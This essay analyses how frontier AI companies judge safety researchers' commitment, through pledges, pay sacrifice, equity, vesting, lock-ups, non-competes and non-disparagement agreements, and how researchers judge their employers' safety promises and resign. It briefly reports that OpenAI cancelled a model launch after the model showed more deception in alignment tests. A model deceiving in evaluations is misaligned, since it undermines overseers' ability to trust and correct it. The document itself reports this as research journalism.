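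Most of the evidence so far comes from promises. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The company will learn more then from who donates shares than it can now from who has pledged to. Some will use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. Charities may wait years for that money, but contributing it is a costly signal right away, because the donor can't take it back.

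Applicants can join the scheme only after Anthropic has hired them, so none of this helps the company choose among them. Some candidates have already promised part of their income to charity, often through the 10% pledge run by Giving What We Can. A record of several years' donations would be harder to fake than the pledge, though few employers would feel comfortable asking for one.

### Votes for employees who give

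Anthropic's staff may also gain some influence over the company by pledging shares to charity. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Class E stock, which is for employees other than the co-founders and carries votes on a limited range of matters but no right to profits. According to one published commentary's interpretation of the prospectus, these votes are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged. NDTV Profit doesn't mention a link between votes and pledges, so the link is best treated as unconfirmed.

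If the commentary is right, the votes make pledging more attractive mainly to people who care about the company's decisions, because they can't be sold or turned into dividends. A bonus for donors would also attract people who just wanted the bonus. The votes could therefore strengthen the signal that matching weakens.

However, people can care about the company's decisions for reasons other than safety. An employee who thinks Anthropic is too cautious, and that this is holding down the value of her remaining shares, would also want a vote, and so might someone who enjoys being influential. Because the votes cover only limited matters, few people are likely to give away a large part of their wealth to get them.

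### Pay given up in the past

A researcher who turned down better-paid work before applying has already signaled her commitment by giving up income. Employers can see part of this on a CV. If she left a frontier company for a university, for instance, she almost certainly took a pay cut. But they can't see whether she left because she expected to be forced out, or whether she was already so wealthy that the pay cut made little difference to her.

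Asking applicants for pay figures is awkward and sometimes illegal. California, where several frontier AI companies have their headquarters, bars employers from asking applicants what they earned in previous jobs, although applicants may volunteer it. Those who gave up a lot of pay will naturally mention it. An employer should therefore be a little more doubtful about those who don't, though some are just private about money or don't know that mentioning it would help.

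Candidates can exaggerate what they gave up. They can count a recruiter's friendly message as an offer, or quote the value of a share package as though it were cash. A written offer with a salary and a date is better evidence, and a researcher who resigned and lost unvested shares has even better evidence.

The date of a sacrifice matters as much as its size. Someone who took a poorly paid safety job in 2012 could not have known that the field would later lead to some of the best salaries in technology, whereas someone who takes one in 2026 may be making an investment, since two years at a respected nonprofit could lead to a job at Anthropic. But an employer that relies on old sacrifices will favour people who have been in the field for a long time, and many of its best applicants were still at school in 2012.

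### Long hours

Employers who can't observe commitment directly may judge it by the hours people work. In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) studied this practice at two large American law firms. Partners in such firms share the income, so each wants the others to work hard. They can't tell how hard an associate (a junior lawyer) will work after becoming a partner, so they judge associates by the hours they bill now. This gives associates who would prefer a shorter week a reason to match the hours of those who like a long one, and the firm responds by expecting even more. Most associates in the study said they would prefer shorter hours to a pay rise.

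Suppose committed researchers at a laboratory would like to work 50 hours a week and others would like to work 40. If the laboratory promotes people who work 50, the others will do so too, as long as the promotion is worth ten extra hours to them. If the promotion is worth up to 20 extra hours to them, committed researchers have to work more than 60 to stand out, and the others go back to 40. The laboratory can now tell who is committed, but the researchers it most wants to keep are working over ten hours a week more than they would like.

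Long hours are also ambiguous evidence of commitment. Ambitious people work them for promotion, and slow people work them to keep up. Parents give up more by working late, because the evening may be their only time with their children. A committed parent who leaves at five can therefore look less dedicated than a colleague who stays late to be with friends.

### Belonging to the community

Many AI safety researchers, particularly around San Francisco, also live, eat and make friends with other people in the field. An interviewer may take years of involvement in this community as a sign that a candidate believes in the work.

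Iannaccone (1992) explained in *Sacrifice and Stigma* how some religious groups can benefit from demanding odd clothes or restricted diets, which seem to make their members worse off. In his account, people get more out of a group when the other members take part enthusiastically, so people who rarely turn up still benefit from everyone else's effort. The group can't easily measure enthusiasm, but if its rules make life outside the group less enjoyable, half-hearted people stay away and those who join take part more.

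For example, someone might value an evening with the group at $40 and an evening elsewhere at $60. She and others like her go elsewhere. If the group adopts a rule that halves the value of members' evenings elsewhere, hers are worth $30, so she spends the evening with the group. When everyone does the same, the evening becomes worth $70 to each of them, and she is better off than before the rule. A person whose evenings elsewhere are worth $150 will refuse to join, however much she agrees with the group's beliefs.

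Moving to an expensive city and spending most evenings with colleagues has some of the same effects as a deliberate test of commitment, although nobody designed AI safety's social life as one. A researcher with a spouse's career to consider, old friends nearby and a good job outside the field gives up more by joining in than a recent graduate does. Community membership therefore has the same weakness as low pay, since it is easiest for people with little to lose.

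Much of it is also easy to imitate, even by accident. One person working in AI safety was bothered to find that he had copied the gestures and speaking rhythm of people around him so closely that someone else could tell who they were. Newcomers can learn the vocabulary in a few weeks. But an uncommitted person would need years to produce a long public record of arguments about AI risk, including some they later admitted were wrong.

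Employers can overestimate a candidate's commitment by counting related signs of membership separately. Suppose a quarter of candidates are committed, which makes the odds one to three. One candidate lives in a shared house with other researchers, has signed a giving pledge and knows the books popular in the field. Each of these facts is twice as common among committed people as among others. If the three were independent, they would raise the odds to eight to three, or a 73% probability. But someone who simply wanted to fit in might do all three. If that wish explains all of them, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than any one alone, and the odds would be about two to three, or 40%.

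### The case for filtering, and its costs

Employers have good reasons to screen for commitment, because safety research is hard to check and a frontier company may one day need its staff to support an expensive delay. A safety organisation with plenty of applicants might reasonably accept a filter that turns away many good people if it keeps out a few bad ones.

Culture interviews can also encourage conformity. An interviewer who agrees with the company's beliefs will tend to prefer candidates who share them, and may mistake disagreement about strategy for lack of commitment. A researcher could care deeply about AI risk and still think Anthropic makes it worse by building frontier models. She might be rejected after a culture interview or learn to keep quiet, but a safety team needs people who will point out when the company is fooling itself. Interviewers could reduce this problem by asking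 what the candidate thinks the company is getting wrong and giving credit for a well-informed answer.

Filters for commitment may also contribute to burnout. In a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% said they had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and many worked outside AI safety, so the figures don't reliably show how common burnout is among safety researchers. They also can't show whether filters for commitment cause it. People who believe their work might prevent a catastrophe may find it hard to stop even if no manager rewards them for staying late. An employer that selects for this belief and then treats exhaustion as a sign of sincerity will probably make the problem worse.

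Mid-career people face the highest barriers to entering the field. A security engineer with ten years' experience may have skills that a safety organisation badly needs, but the usual way in is a fellowship. She would have to leave her job and perhaps move city for three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. A 22-year-old with few commitments can do that easily, but if the engineer has children and a mortgage, it might be irresponsible. An employer could not then infer from her refusal how seriously she takes the risks of AI.

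Some people in the field want to recruit such candidates directly. The organisers of one recent event used competition results to pick some of the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks about AI safety, and helped those interested apply for jobs. Supporters of this approach would combine it with grants to cover the cost of changing career. A critic replied that the existing obstacles are useful because they select for committed people, but he conceded that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were.

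For experienced recruits, the obstacles add little information. Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year and a nonprofit offers her $200,000. By accepting, she gives up $200,000 a year, which is already strong evidence of commitment. If she first had to complete a three-month fellowship with a $25,000 stipend, she would lose another $75,000 and risk ending up without a job. The nonprofit would learn more about her ability from a week-long trial paid at her normal rate.

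## Equity, vesting and contract terms that hold people in place

A company that misjudges a recruit's commitment may keep her anyway, because leaving can cost her a lot of money, mostly in shares that the company has promised her but she doesn't own yet. Her contract may also discourage her from leaving, for example by barring her from working for months afterwards or from ever criticising the company.

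### Options, share units and vesting

An option lets an employee buy a share at a set exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, someone with an exercise price of $10 gains $40 by buying when the share is worth $50. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge. If the share price fell to $8, nobody would use the option, but the RSU would still be worth $8.

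Technology companies often spread vesting over four years, with a "cliff" at the end of the first. With a grant of 20,000 shares, an employee receives nothing until she has worked for 12 months, when 5,000 shares vest at once. The rest vest in smaller steps. Someone who wants to quit after 11 months therefore has a strong reason to wait a few weeks, but much less reason to wait after that.

Even vested options can hold people at a private company. Many expire about three months after the holder leaves, and exercising them takes cash. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 vested options with an exercise price of $1, and the shares are worth $50. She would have to pay $100,000 for the shares. American tax law generally treats the gain on one common type of option as income, so at a tax rate of 40% she would owe almost $2 million more. She may be unable to sell shares to raise the money, because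 they don't trade publicly. If she can't borrow it either, she may stay until the company lists or arranges a sale. Some companies give departing employees several years to decide, which largely solves the problem.

Restricted stock units (RSUs) at private companies often vest only once the employee has worked there for a set time and the company has gone public or been sold. An employee who has met the time condition can usually leave and still receive the shares if the other condition is met later.

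### When the share price rises tenfold

Suppose a researcher joins with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and after two years the share price has risen tenfold. The vested and unvested halves are now worth $20 million each. If she leaves, she forfeits the unvested half, whatever she thinks of the mission. She would have forfeited only $2 million if the price had stayed the same.

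If she stays for the other two years, she earns $10 million a year on top of her salary. The nonprofit evaluator in the earlier example valued her employer's mission at $150,000 a year, so this much money would outweigh even a commitment several times as strong. An employer therefore can't learn much about a researcher's motives from her decision to stay. A rival can still hire her by replacing the shares she would lose, which may partly explain why some of Meta's offers in 2025 were so large.

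The shares give her less reason to stay as they vest, because she has less to lose and more to live on. If these shares are all her wealth, leaving after two years would cut it from $40 million to $20 million, while leaving after three would cut it to $30 million. Companies often make further grants to people whose first one is running out, but a new grant starts at the current share price. The price would have to rise sharply again to make the new grant as hard to give up as the first.

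A tenfold rise in share price is realistic. Investors paid $5.61 for an Anthropic share in early 2025 and $58.90 in early summer 2026, adjusted for a later share split, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site Aktiencheck. If staff grants had used the same prices, a $4 million grant from early 2025 would have been worth about $59 million when the company listed at $83 a share in November 2026. A $4 million grant from early summer 2026 would have been worth $5.6 million.

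This complicates Amodei's argument for refusing to match Meta's offers. He didn't want one researcher to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because a rival had picked her, but different hiring dates can create the same gap at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

The options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion in June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to IBTimes UK. The other $48.1 billion depended on conditions that holders had yet to meet, mainly staying at the company. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports figures for the end of September from a later version of the filing, with a total gain of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested gain had therefore fallen slightly, to about $46 billion, even though the total had grown by a fifth.

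The options also give some employees a much stronger reason to stay than others. The average exercise price was $2.91, and options granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, so people who joined early probably hold much of the gain. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so most of its current staff joined after the cheapest options were granted.

RSUs also tie staff to the company. In June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of RSU costs that it had yet to expense and expected to do so over an average of about 2.1 years. Accountants normally value RSUs at the share price on the day of the grant, so after a large rise in that price, staff would lose considerably more than $23.7 billion by leaving.

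The filing doesn't show how the equity is divided among individuals. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each after the listing. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Both estimates come from models based on guesses about when people joined and how much they have sold.

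### Buybacks before a listing

Employees of a private company can sell vested shares through a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy them at a set price. In 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

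The next offer was far larger. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) put its likely size at $5 billion to $6 billion. By the time the offer closed in April 2026, Anthropic had bought 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion. Those shares would have been worth $14.9 billion at the listing price seven months later.

A buyback makes it easier to leave, because someone with $5 million in the bank can live on a nonprofit's salary. It can also be a reason to stay, if she must complete two years' service to qualify or hopes for a higher price in the next buyback. She still forfeits her unvested shares if she leaves. But without buybacks, a private company might lose people to a publicly traded rival whose shares they could sell as soon as they vested.

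OpenAI has held several such sales. In late 2024 it arranged for the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy shares at $210 each. The sale was open to about 400 current and former employees, who had to have received their units more than two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that OpenAI had tripled the limit per person to $30 million and about 75 people sold the maximum.

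OpenAI had authorised share sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but sales came to $6.6 billion, about a third less. According to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), people inside the company saw this as a sign of confidence in its prospects. Some employees might equally have kept shares to defer tax, and the 75 who sold the maximum may have wanted to sell more. Even if employees did expect the shares to rise, that would not show they were committed to the company's mission.

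finanzen.net's *OpenAI-Aktie* reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of its shares in August 2026 with its own money, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so staff still depend on the company to decide when and how much they can sell.

### OpenAI drops the cliff

In April 2025, OpenAI shortened the wait before new employees' first shares vest from 12 months to six, and that December it told staff it was abolishing the wait. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI said the aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any equity, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

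OpenAI probably dropped its one-year vesting cliff mainly to compete for recruits. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* argues that missing out on a top researcher is a bigger risk to the company than having someone leave after six months with a lot of money. A candidate comparing two offers will prefer the one whose equity vests from the first day, especially if she would forfeit shares by leaving her current company.

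The change also helps a safety researcher who discovers that the job isn't what her interviewers described. If her $4 million grant vests evenly from the start, she can leave after three months with $250,000 of shares. Under the six-month rule she would have left with nothing, or kept quiet for another three months.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Insiders at newly listed companies usually agree not to sell their shares for a period, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic lifts its lock-up in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the annual results in early 2027.

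Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after those two opportunities, most employees must fix the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in a written plan. Many will then have to wait 60 days before the sale, twice the legal minimum for such plans. Most companies ask only senior executives to use them. One adviser to Anthropic staff said that Anthropic's requirement could let managers discuss sensitive business information more openly, because employees couldn't trade on what they heard.

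A lock-up gives employees little reason to stay. It covers former employees too, so a researcher who quits keeps her vested shares and can sell them on the same dates as her old colleagues. But it keeps most of her wealth in one company for longer. The founders face the tightest limits. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says they must generally hold their remaining shares for up to a year, although they can transfer up to 29% after about six months. They could sell some shares in the listing itself, and Amodei sold about $280 million worth.

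The listing therefore made it easier for early employees to leave, because they now have a market price for their vested shares and dates on which they can sell them. They would still give up their unvested shares by leaving, and the value of those now changes every day. The shares opened at $111.50, fell to $73.85 within a week and closed at $126 on 4 December. For a researcher whose unvested shares were worth $20 million at the listing price, the cost of leaving rose from $17.8 million at the lowest point to $30.4 million nine days later, even if her view of the mission stayed the same.

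A long fall in the share price would matter more, because employees who received their grants at a high price would have less reason to stay, while an early recruit with options at $1.30 would still have a fortune to lose. Anthropic might then find it hardest to keep its most recent hires, including those Amodei reportedly suspects of coming for the money.

### OpenAI's agreements not to criticise

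A company can also threaten to take back equity that an employee has already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

This was a much stronger restraint than ordinary vesting. The researcher in the invented example would forfeit $20 million in unvested equity by leaving after two years. Under terms like OpenAI's, leaving without signing could also have cost her the $20 million that had already vested. The company could therefore make her choose between keeping that money and being free to criticise it. At least one safety researcher refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity.

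OpenAI could also apply pressure through its tender offers. Its shares didn't trade publicly, so former staff excluded from an offer might be unable to sell for years. The documents that Vox published gave the company wide discretion over who took part.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred the company from disparaging them. CNBC reported in June that former employees would also be able to sell as much equity as current ones in future tender offers.

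OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but people who believed it had reason to keep quiet. Their silence matters more in safety than in most jobs, because departing safety staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders what happens inside a frontier company. It also made it harder for recruits to judge what they were joining. A few weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said that it had stopped using them as standard and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

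### Non-compete periods at Google DeepMind

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in the UK had such clauses in their contracts, lasting six months for some researchers and up to a year for senior ones. The company could keep paying people while they waited. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape.

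Even on full pay, a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models could find much of her knowledge out of date. A rival that has to wait a year for her will also offer less, and may hire someone else. The effect on a nonprofit's offer could be weaker. If the clause is worded to cover only competing businesses, a safety researcher might be able to start at a university or a government institute immediately. It is less clear whether she could do the same at an evaluation group that works with DeepMind's rivals.

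California law voids almost all employee non-competes. Since 2024 the ban has been written to cover contracts signed anywhere and at any time, though it is unclear how much this protects someone who signed in London and wants to join a company in San Francisco. The ban doesn't stop employers from cancelling unvested shares when someone leaves, so Californian companies have to rely on equity for some of the retention that non-competes provide elsewhere.

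UK courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. A six-month non-compete for a senior model developer is easier to defend than a year-long one for a junior researcher. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023, but it had not become law by late 2025, when a new government asked for views on several options, including banning non-competes completely. Few researchers would want to fight a company as rich as Google in court, so even a clause that a judge might reject can keep them from leaving.

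### Safety researchers as shareholders

Equity creates a different problem for safety staff, because it gives them a financial interest in decisions they are supposed to judge. Suppose the researcher with $20 million of vested shares and $20 million of unvested ones finds that a new model behaves dangerously. If she recommends a delay and the delay lowers the share price by 10%, her shares lose $4 million in value. Even if she is honest, she may look for reasons to doubt the result.

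Equity gives staff some reason to prevent disasters, because they lose money if the company fails. If releasing the model might cause an accident that made the shares worthless, her $40 million would be at risk. But she would be better off financially with the delay only if the chance of that accident were above 10%. At 5%, the release would cost her $2 million on average and the delay $4 million. If the accident could also kill thousands of people, a 5% chance would be intolerable to everyone else, but the share price reflects harm to outsiders only so far as the company would have to pay for it.

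Options can make this worse by rewarding risk. If a release is equally likely to move a $100 share to $150 or to $50, a shareholder neither gains nor loses on average, but someone with a new option to buy at $100 gains $50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Anthropic's older options have such low exercise prices that they behave almost like shares, as do RSUs, so both probably do little to reward risk in this way.

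Caution doesn't always lower the share price, either. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. A later Aktiencheck article, also called *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), says that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But it also mentions that Anthropic joined major share indexes, which forces some funds to buy, and that an analyst forecast strong growth, so the delay may have added little to the rise, or even reduced it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Safety staff have no conflict of interest when it manages both, so the objection applies only to cases in which the careful choice loses money.

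Equity can also make people more independent. A researcher who has sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign over a decision she thinks reckless, or to spend the rest of her career at a nonprofit. She can also fund other people's safety research, and many of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity. But this independence comes only from money she has already taken out of the company. While she still holds shares, even an entirely unselfish researcher has a reason to want a higher share price, because it would increase her future donations. A charity that expects to receive her shares has the same reason.

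The conflict should be weaker at Google DeepMind. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from other businesses, so delaying one model may hardly affect its share price. Alphabet has also been publicly traded for years, so staff can sell their shares soon after they vest. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the value of staff equity depends almost entirely on the models that the safety staff test.

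Companies could reduce this conflict of interest by paying safety staff more in cash or letting them sell their shares earlier than their colleagues. Either change would weaken the incentive to stay, and cash would not remove the conflict entirely, since salaries also depend on the company doing well. Companies could also give the final decision to people with no shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to elect most of the directors, holds a class of stock that pays nothing however well the company does. But Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Both groups own shares, so their votes in a dispute over an expensive delay would affect the value of their own holdings.

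## Employers' promises about the mission, and resignations when they are doubted

Researchers also have to judge their employers' motives. A company can claim to put safety first as easily as a candidate can, and a researcher who believes a false claim may not only lose pay but also spend years helping to sell models she thinks are dangerous.

### What a stated purpose is worth to an employer

Employers have a financial reason to claim a social purpose. In a 2016 paper in *Organization Science*, Vanessa Burbano reported experiments in two online marketplaces for short tasks. She told only some prospective workers about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers asked for less pay for the same work, and the effect was strongest among the better performers.

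Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up a real firm and advertised data-entry work at $11 or $15 an hour. They also told some job seekers that the work served a social purpose. This message brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as the extra $4 an hour did. The people it attracted were more productive and made fewer mistakes. Combining the message with higher pay had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which is encouraging for a company like Anthropic that offers both.

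These were short, simple jobs, so the workers had little to lose if the employer was exaggerating and little time to find out. A safety researcher stays for years and sees many of the company's decisions from inside. Her employer's claims may affect her more than they would a data-entry worker, but she is also much more likely to notice if they are exaggerated.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each accept $200,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because their company has promised to delay dangerous models. The promise saves the company $200 million a year. If the company would have delayed those models anyway, making the promise costs it nothing. A rival that does not intend to delay anything can make the same promise and save the same money until its researchers find out. A promise is therefore good evidence of an employer's motives only if breaking it would be expensive or quickly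 noticed.

### Promises that an employer can take back

| Commitment | What the employer gives up | How it can go back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance rights, such as a trust that elects directors | Some control over the company | Change the charter or overrule the trust, usually with other people's consent |
| Published safety policy | Time, if a model fails the policy's tests | Publish a new version |
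| Computing power for a safety team | Capacity that could train or run commercial models | Turn down the team's requests |
| Refusing a contract | The revenue from that contract | Sign a similar one later |
| Cancelling a launch | Sales and perhaps a lead over rivals | Launch a similar model later |

OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team shows how little an outsider can learn from a commitment of computing power. In July 2023 the company set up the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, describes the promise as 20% of the company's total, which would have been far more generous. If a company's capacity doubles every year, 20% of its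 initial capacity is only 2.5% of its capacity in the fourth year.

In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) relays a Fortune colleague's reporting that the team did not get even the smaller amount. Leike complained that his researchers had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had not published a schedule for providing the computing power, so only insiders could tell that it was late. The team lasted less than a year, and its existence probably helped OpenAI recruit throughout that time.

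Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful company takes its place, but that was also true in 2023. The original pledge was valuable to recruits because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A researcher who had turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge had no way to enforce it.

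A safety policy that the company can rewrite is still useful, because a researcher can see when it changes. Anthropic also showed that it was willing to delay without being obliged to when it announced, nine months later, that it was postponing its next training run by six weeks.

Actions that have already cost money are better evidence than promises, because a company can't recover the time or revenue. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic put a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million at risk by insisting on limits to the military use of its models. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did badly in alignment tests and showed more deception. Both companies may have had other reasons, such as protecting their reputations or avoiding lawsuits. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards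 Research warns of declining company values on departure* lists compromises that Anthropic had made by February, including taking money from authoritarian regimes and working with the defence contractor Palantir.

Governance rights are the hardest of these commitments to reverse, but they may go untested for years. Lazzaro pointed out in 2024 that nobody could be sure how Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would remove directors who neglected the mission. The founders' apparent power to overrule the trust adds to the doubt.

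A company makes all its promises more believable by letting outsiders check them. Amodei said in September that Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR verify that it keeps its safety commitments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Such checks would harm a company that planned to break its promises, though how much depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it without permission.

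### When commitment keeps people, and when it drives them out

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people can respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

In most jobs, loyalty means attachment to an employer, while mission commitment is attachment to what the employer is supposed to achieve. Managers can easily confuse the two, because a committed researcher who trusts her employer behaves much like a loyal one.

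Suppose a company pays two researchers $1.6 million each. One cares only about the money. The other values the mission at $0.6 million a year if the company is really advancing it, and thinks the company does equal harm if it is not. If *q* is the probability she gives to the company advancing the mission, then her job is worth

1.6 + 0.6(2*q* − 1)

in millions of dollars a year. At a *q* of 90% it is worth $2.08 million, so a rival would have to offer her $480,000 more than her current pay. If *q* falls to 10%, it is worth only $1.12 million, and she would accept a pay cut of almost $480,000 to leave. Her uncommitted colleague would leave for anything over $1.6 million in either case. Commitment makes her harder to hire away while she trusts the company and easier to hire away once she stops.

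A researcher will probably complain before she leaves, and the company has more reason to listen if she has somewhere else to go. Suppose she asks for computing power that would cost $5 million a year, and she is worth $8 million a year more to the company than her replacement would be. The company should agree if she will otherwise leave, but it can refuse and expect her to stay if no other employer would give her a comparable job.

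Hirschman saw that easy exit can also weaken voice, because people with good alternatives may leave without complaining. Those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. A critic's influence also depends on their value to the business. A company would badly miss someone who makes its models more capable, but its managers might be relieved to lose a safety researcher who keeps delaying launches. The person who improves the models may therefore have more influence over safety than the safety researcher.

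Resigning doesn't fully protect a researcher from the consequences of a dangerous model. Hirschman thought that when an organisation's output affects everyone, a member may stay too long because she fears the output will get worse without her. If she leaves, she still has a reason to criticise the organisation from outside. This would explain why so many departing AI researchers publish letters and essays, while people leaving accountancy firms seldom do.

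OpenAI's staff had already used a collective threat to leave to reverse a board decision. In November 2023 the company's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and Altman returned within days even though the board had the legal right to remove him. According to Transformer, Leike and three other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed. All four had left by mid-May 2024, though one was reportedly fired.

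### The founders of Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Former employees told Nolan that the group mainly doubted whether OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough and could be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. OpenAI said at the time that it supported the move and that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

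Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory for an uncertain start-up, but their shares were worth about $20 billion each on average when the company listed. Almost nobody could have expected that in 2020, so the outcome doesn't show that they left for the money. But later researchers who leave to start a rival can now hope for something similar, which makes their motives harder to judge.

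Anthropic now faces doubts like those its founders had about OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and the researchers he knows may not be typical. But if this belief spreads among people Anthropic wants to hire, its mission will no longer attract them and may put them off.

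### Leike and Kokotajlo, 2024

Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure. His main complaint was that safety culture and processes had come second to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and had "reached a breaking point". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI closed the superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups.

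Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to do almost the same job. He gave up any unvested shares he held at OpenAI, but he did not have to leave the field or accept a charity's salary. Lazzaro noted that the move suggested a company's safety record was becoming a factor in recruitment, and that Anthropic was benefiting most.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, though he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In log wealth, that loss would have been ln(1/0.15) ≈ 1.90, compared with 1.61 for Anthropic's founders if they gave away 80% of their shares. OpenAI later dropped its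 threat to cancel vested equity, but he had already refused, so his decision is still very strong evidence that he meant what he said.

Not everyone who left that year was protesting, so the resignations should not all be counted as votes against the company. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures, including the co-founder John Schulman. He also moved to Anthropic to work on alignment, but said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

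### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked to prevent misuse of the company's models. In his farewell letter he said that the world was in peril and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew (2026).

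In his letter, Sharma doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular promise, and he wrote it about two weeks before the company changed its pause commitment. The letter is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but it is better evidence of his sincerity, because studying poetry was unlikely to improve his job prospects in AI.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times the same week and gave a much more specific reason. OpenAI was introducing advertising in ChatGPT, where users had confided their medical fears and relationship problems. She argued that advertising would create incentives to influence users in ways nobody yet understood, Scripps News reported.

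OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig objected that the company would come under growing financial pressure to abandon those promises. Any researcher assessing an employer's commitments should likewise ask what it would cost to keep them in a few years' time. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment. How much Sharma and Hitzig gave up in pay and shares is not public.

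### Coxon, September 2026

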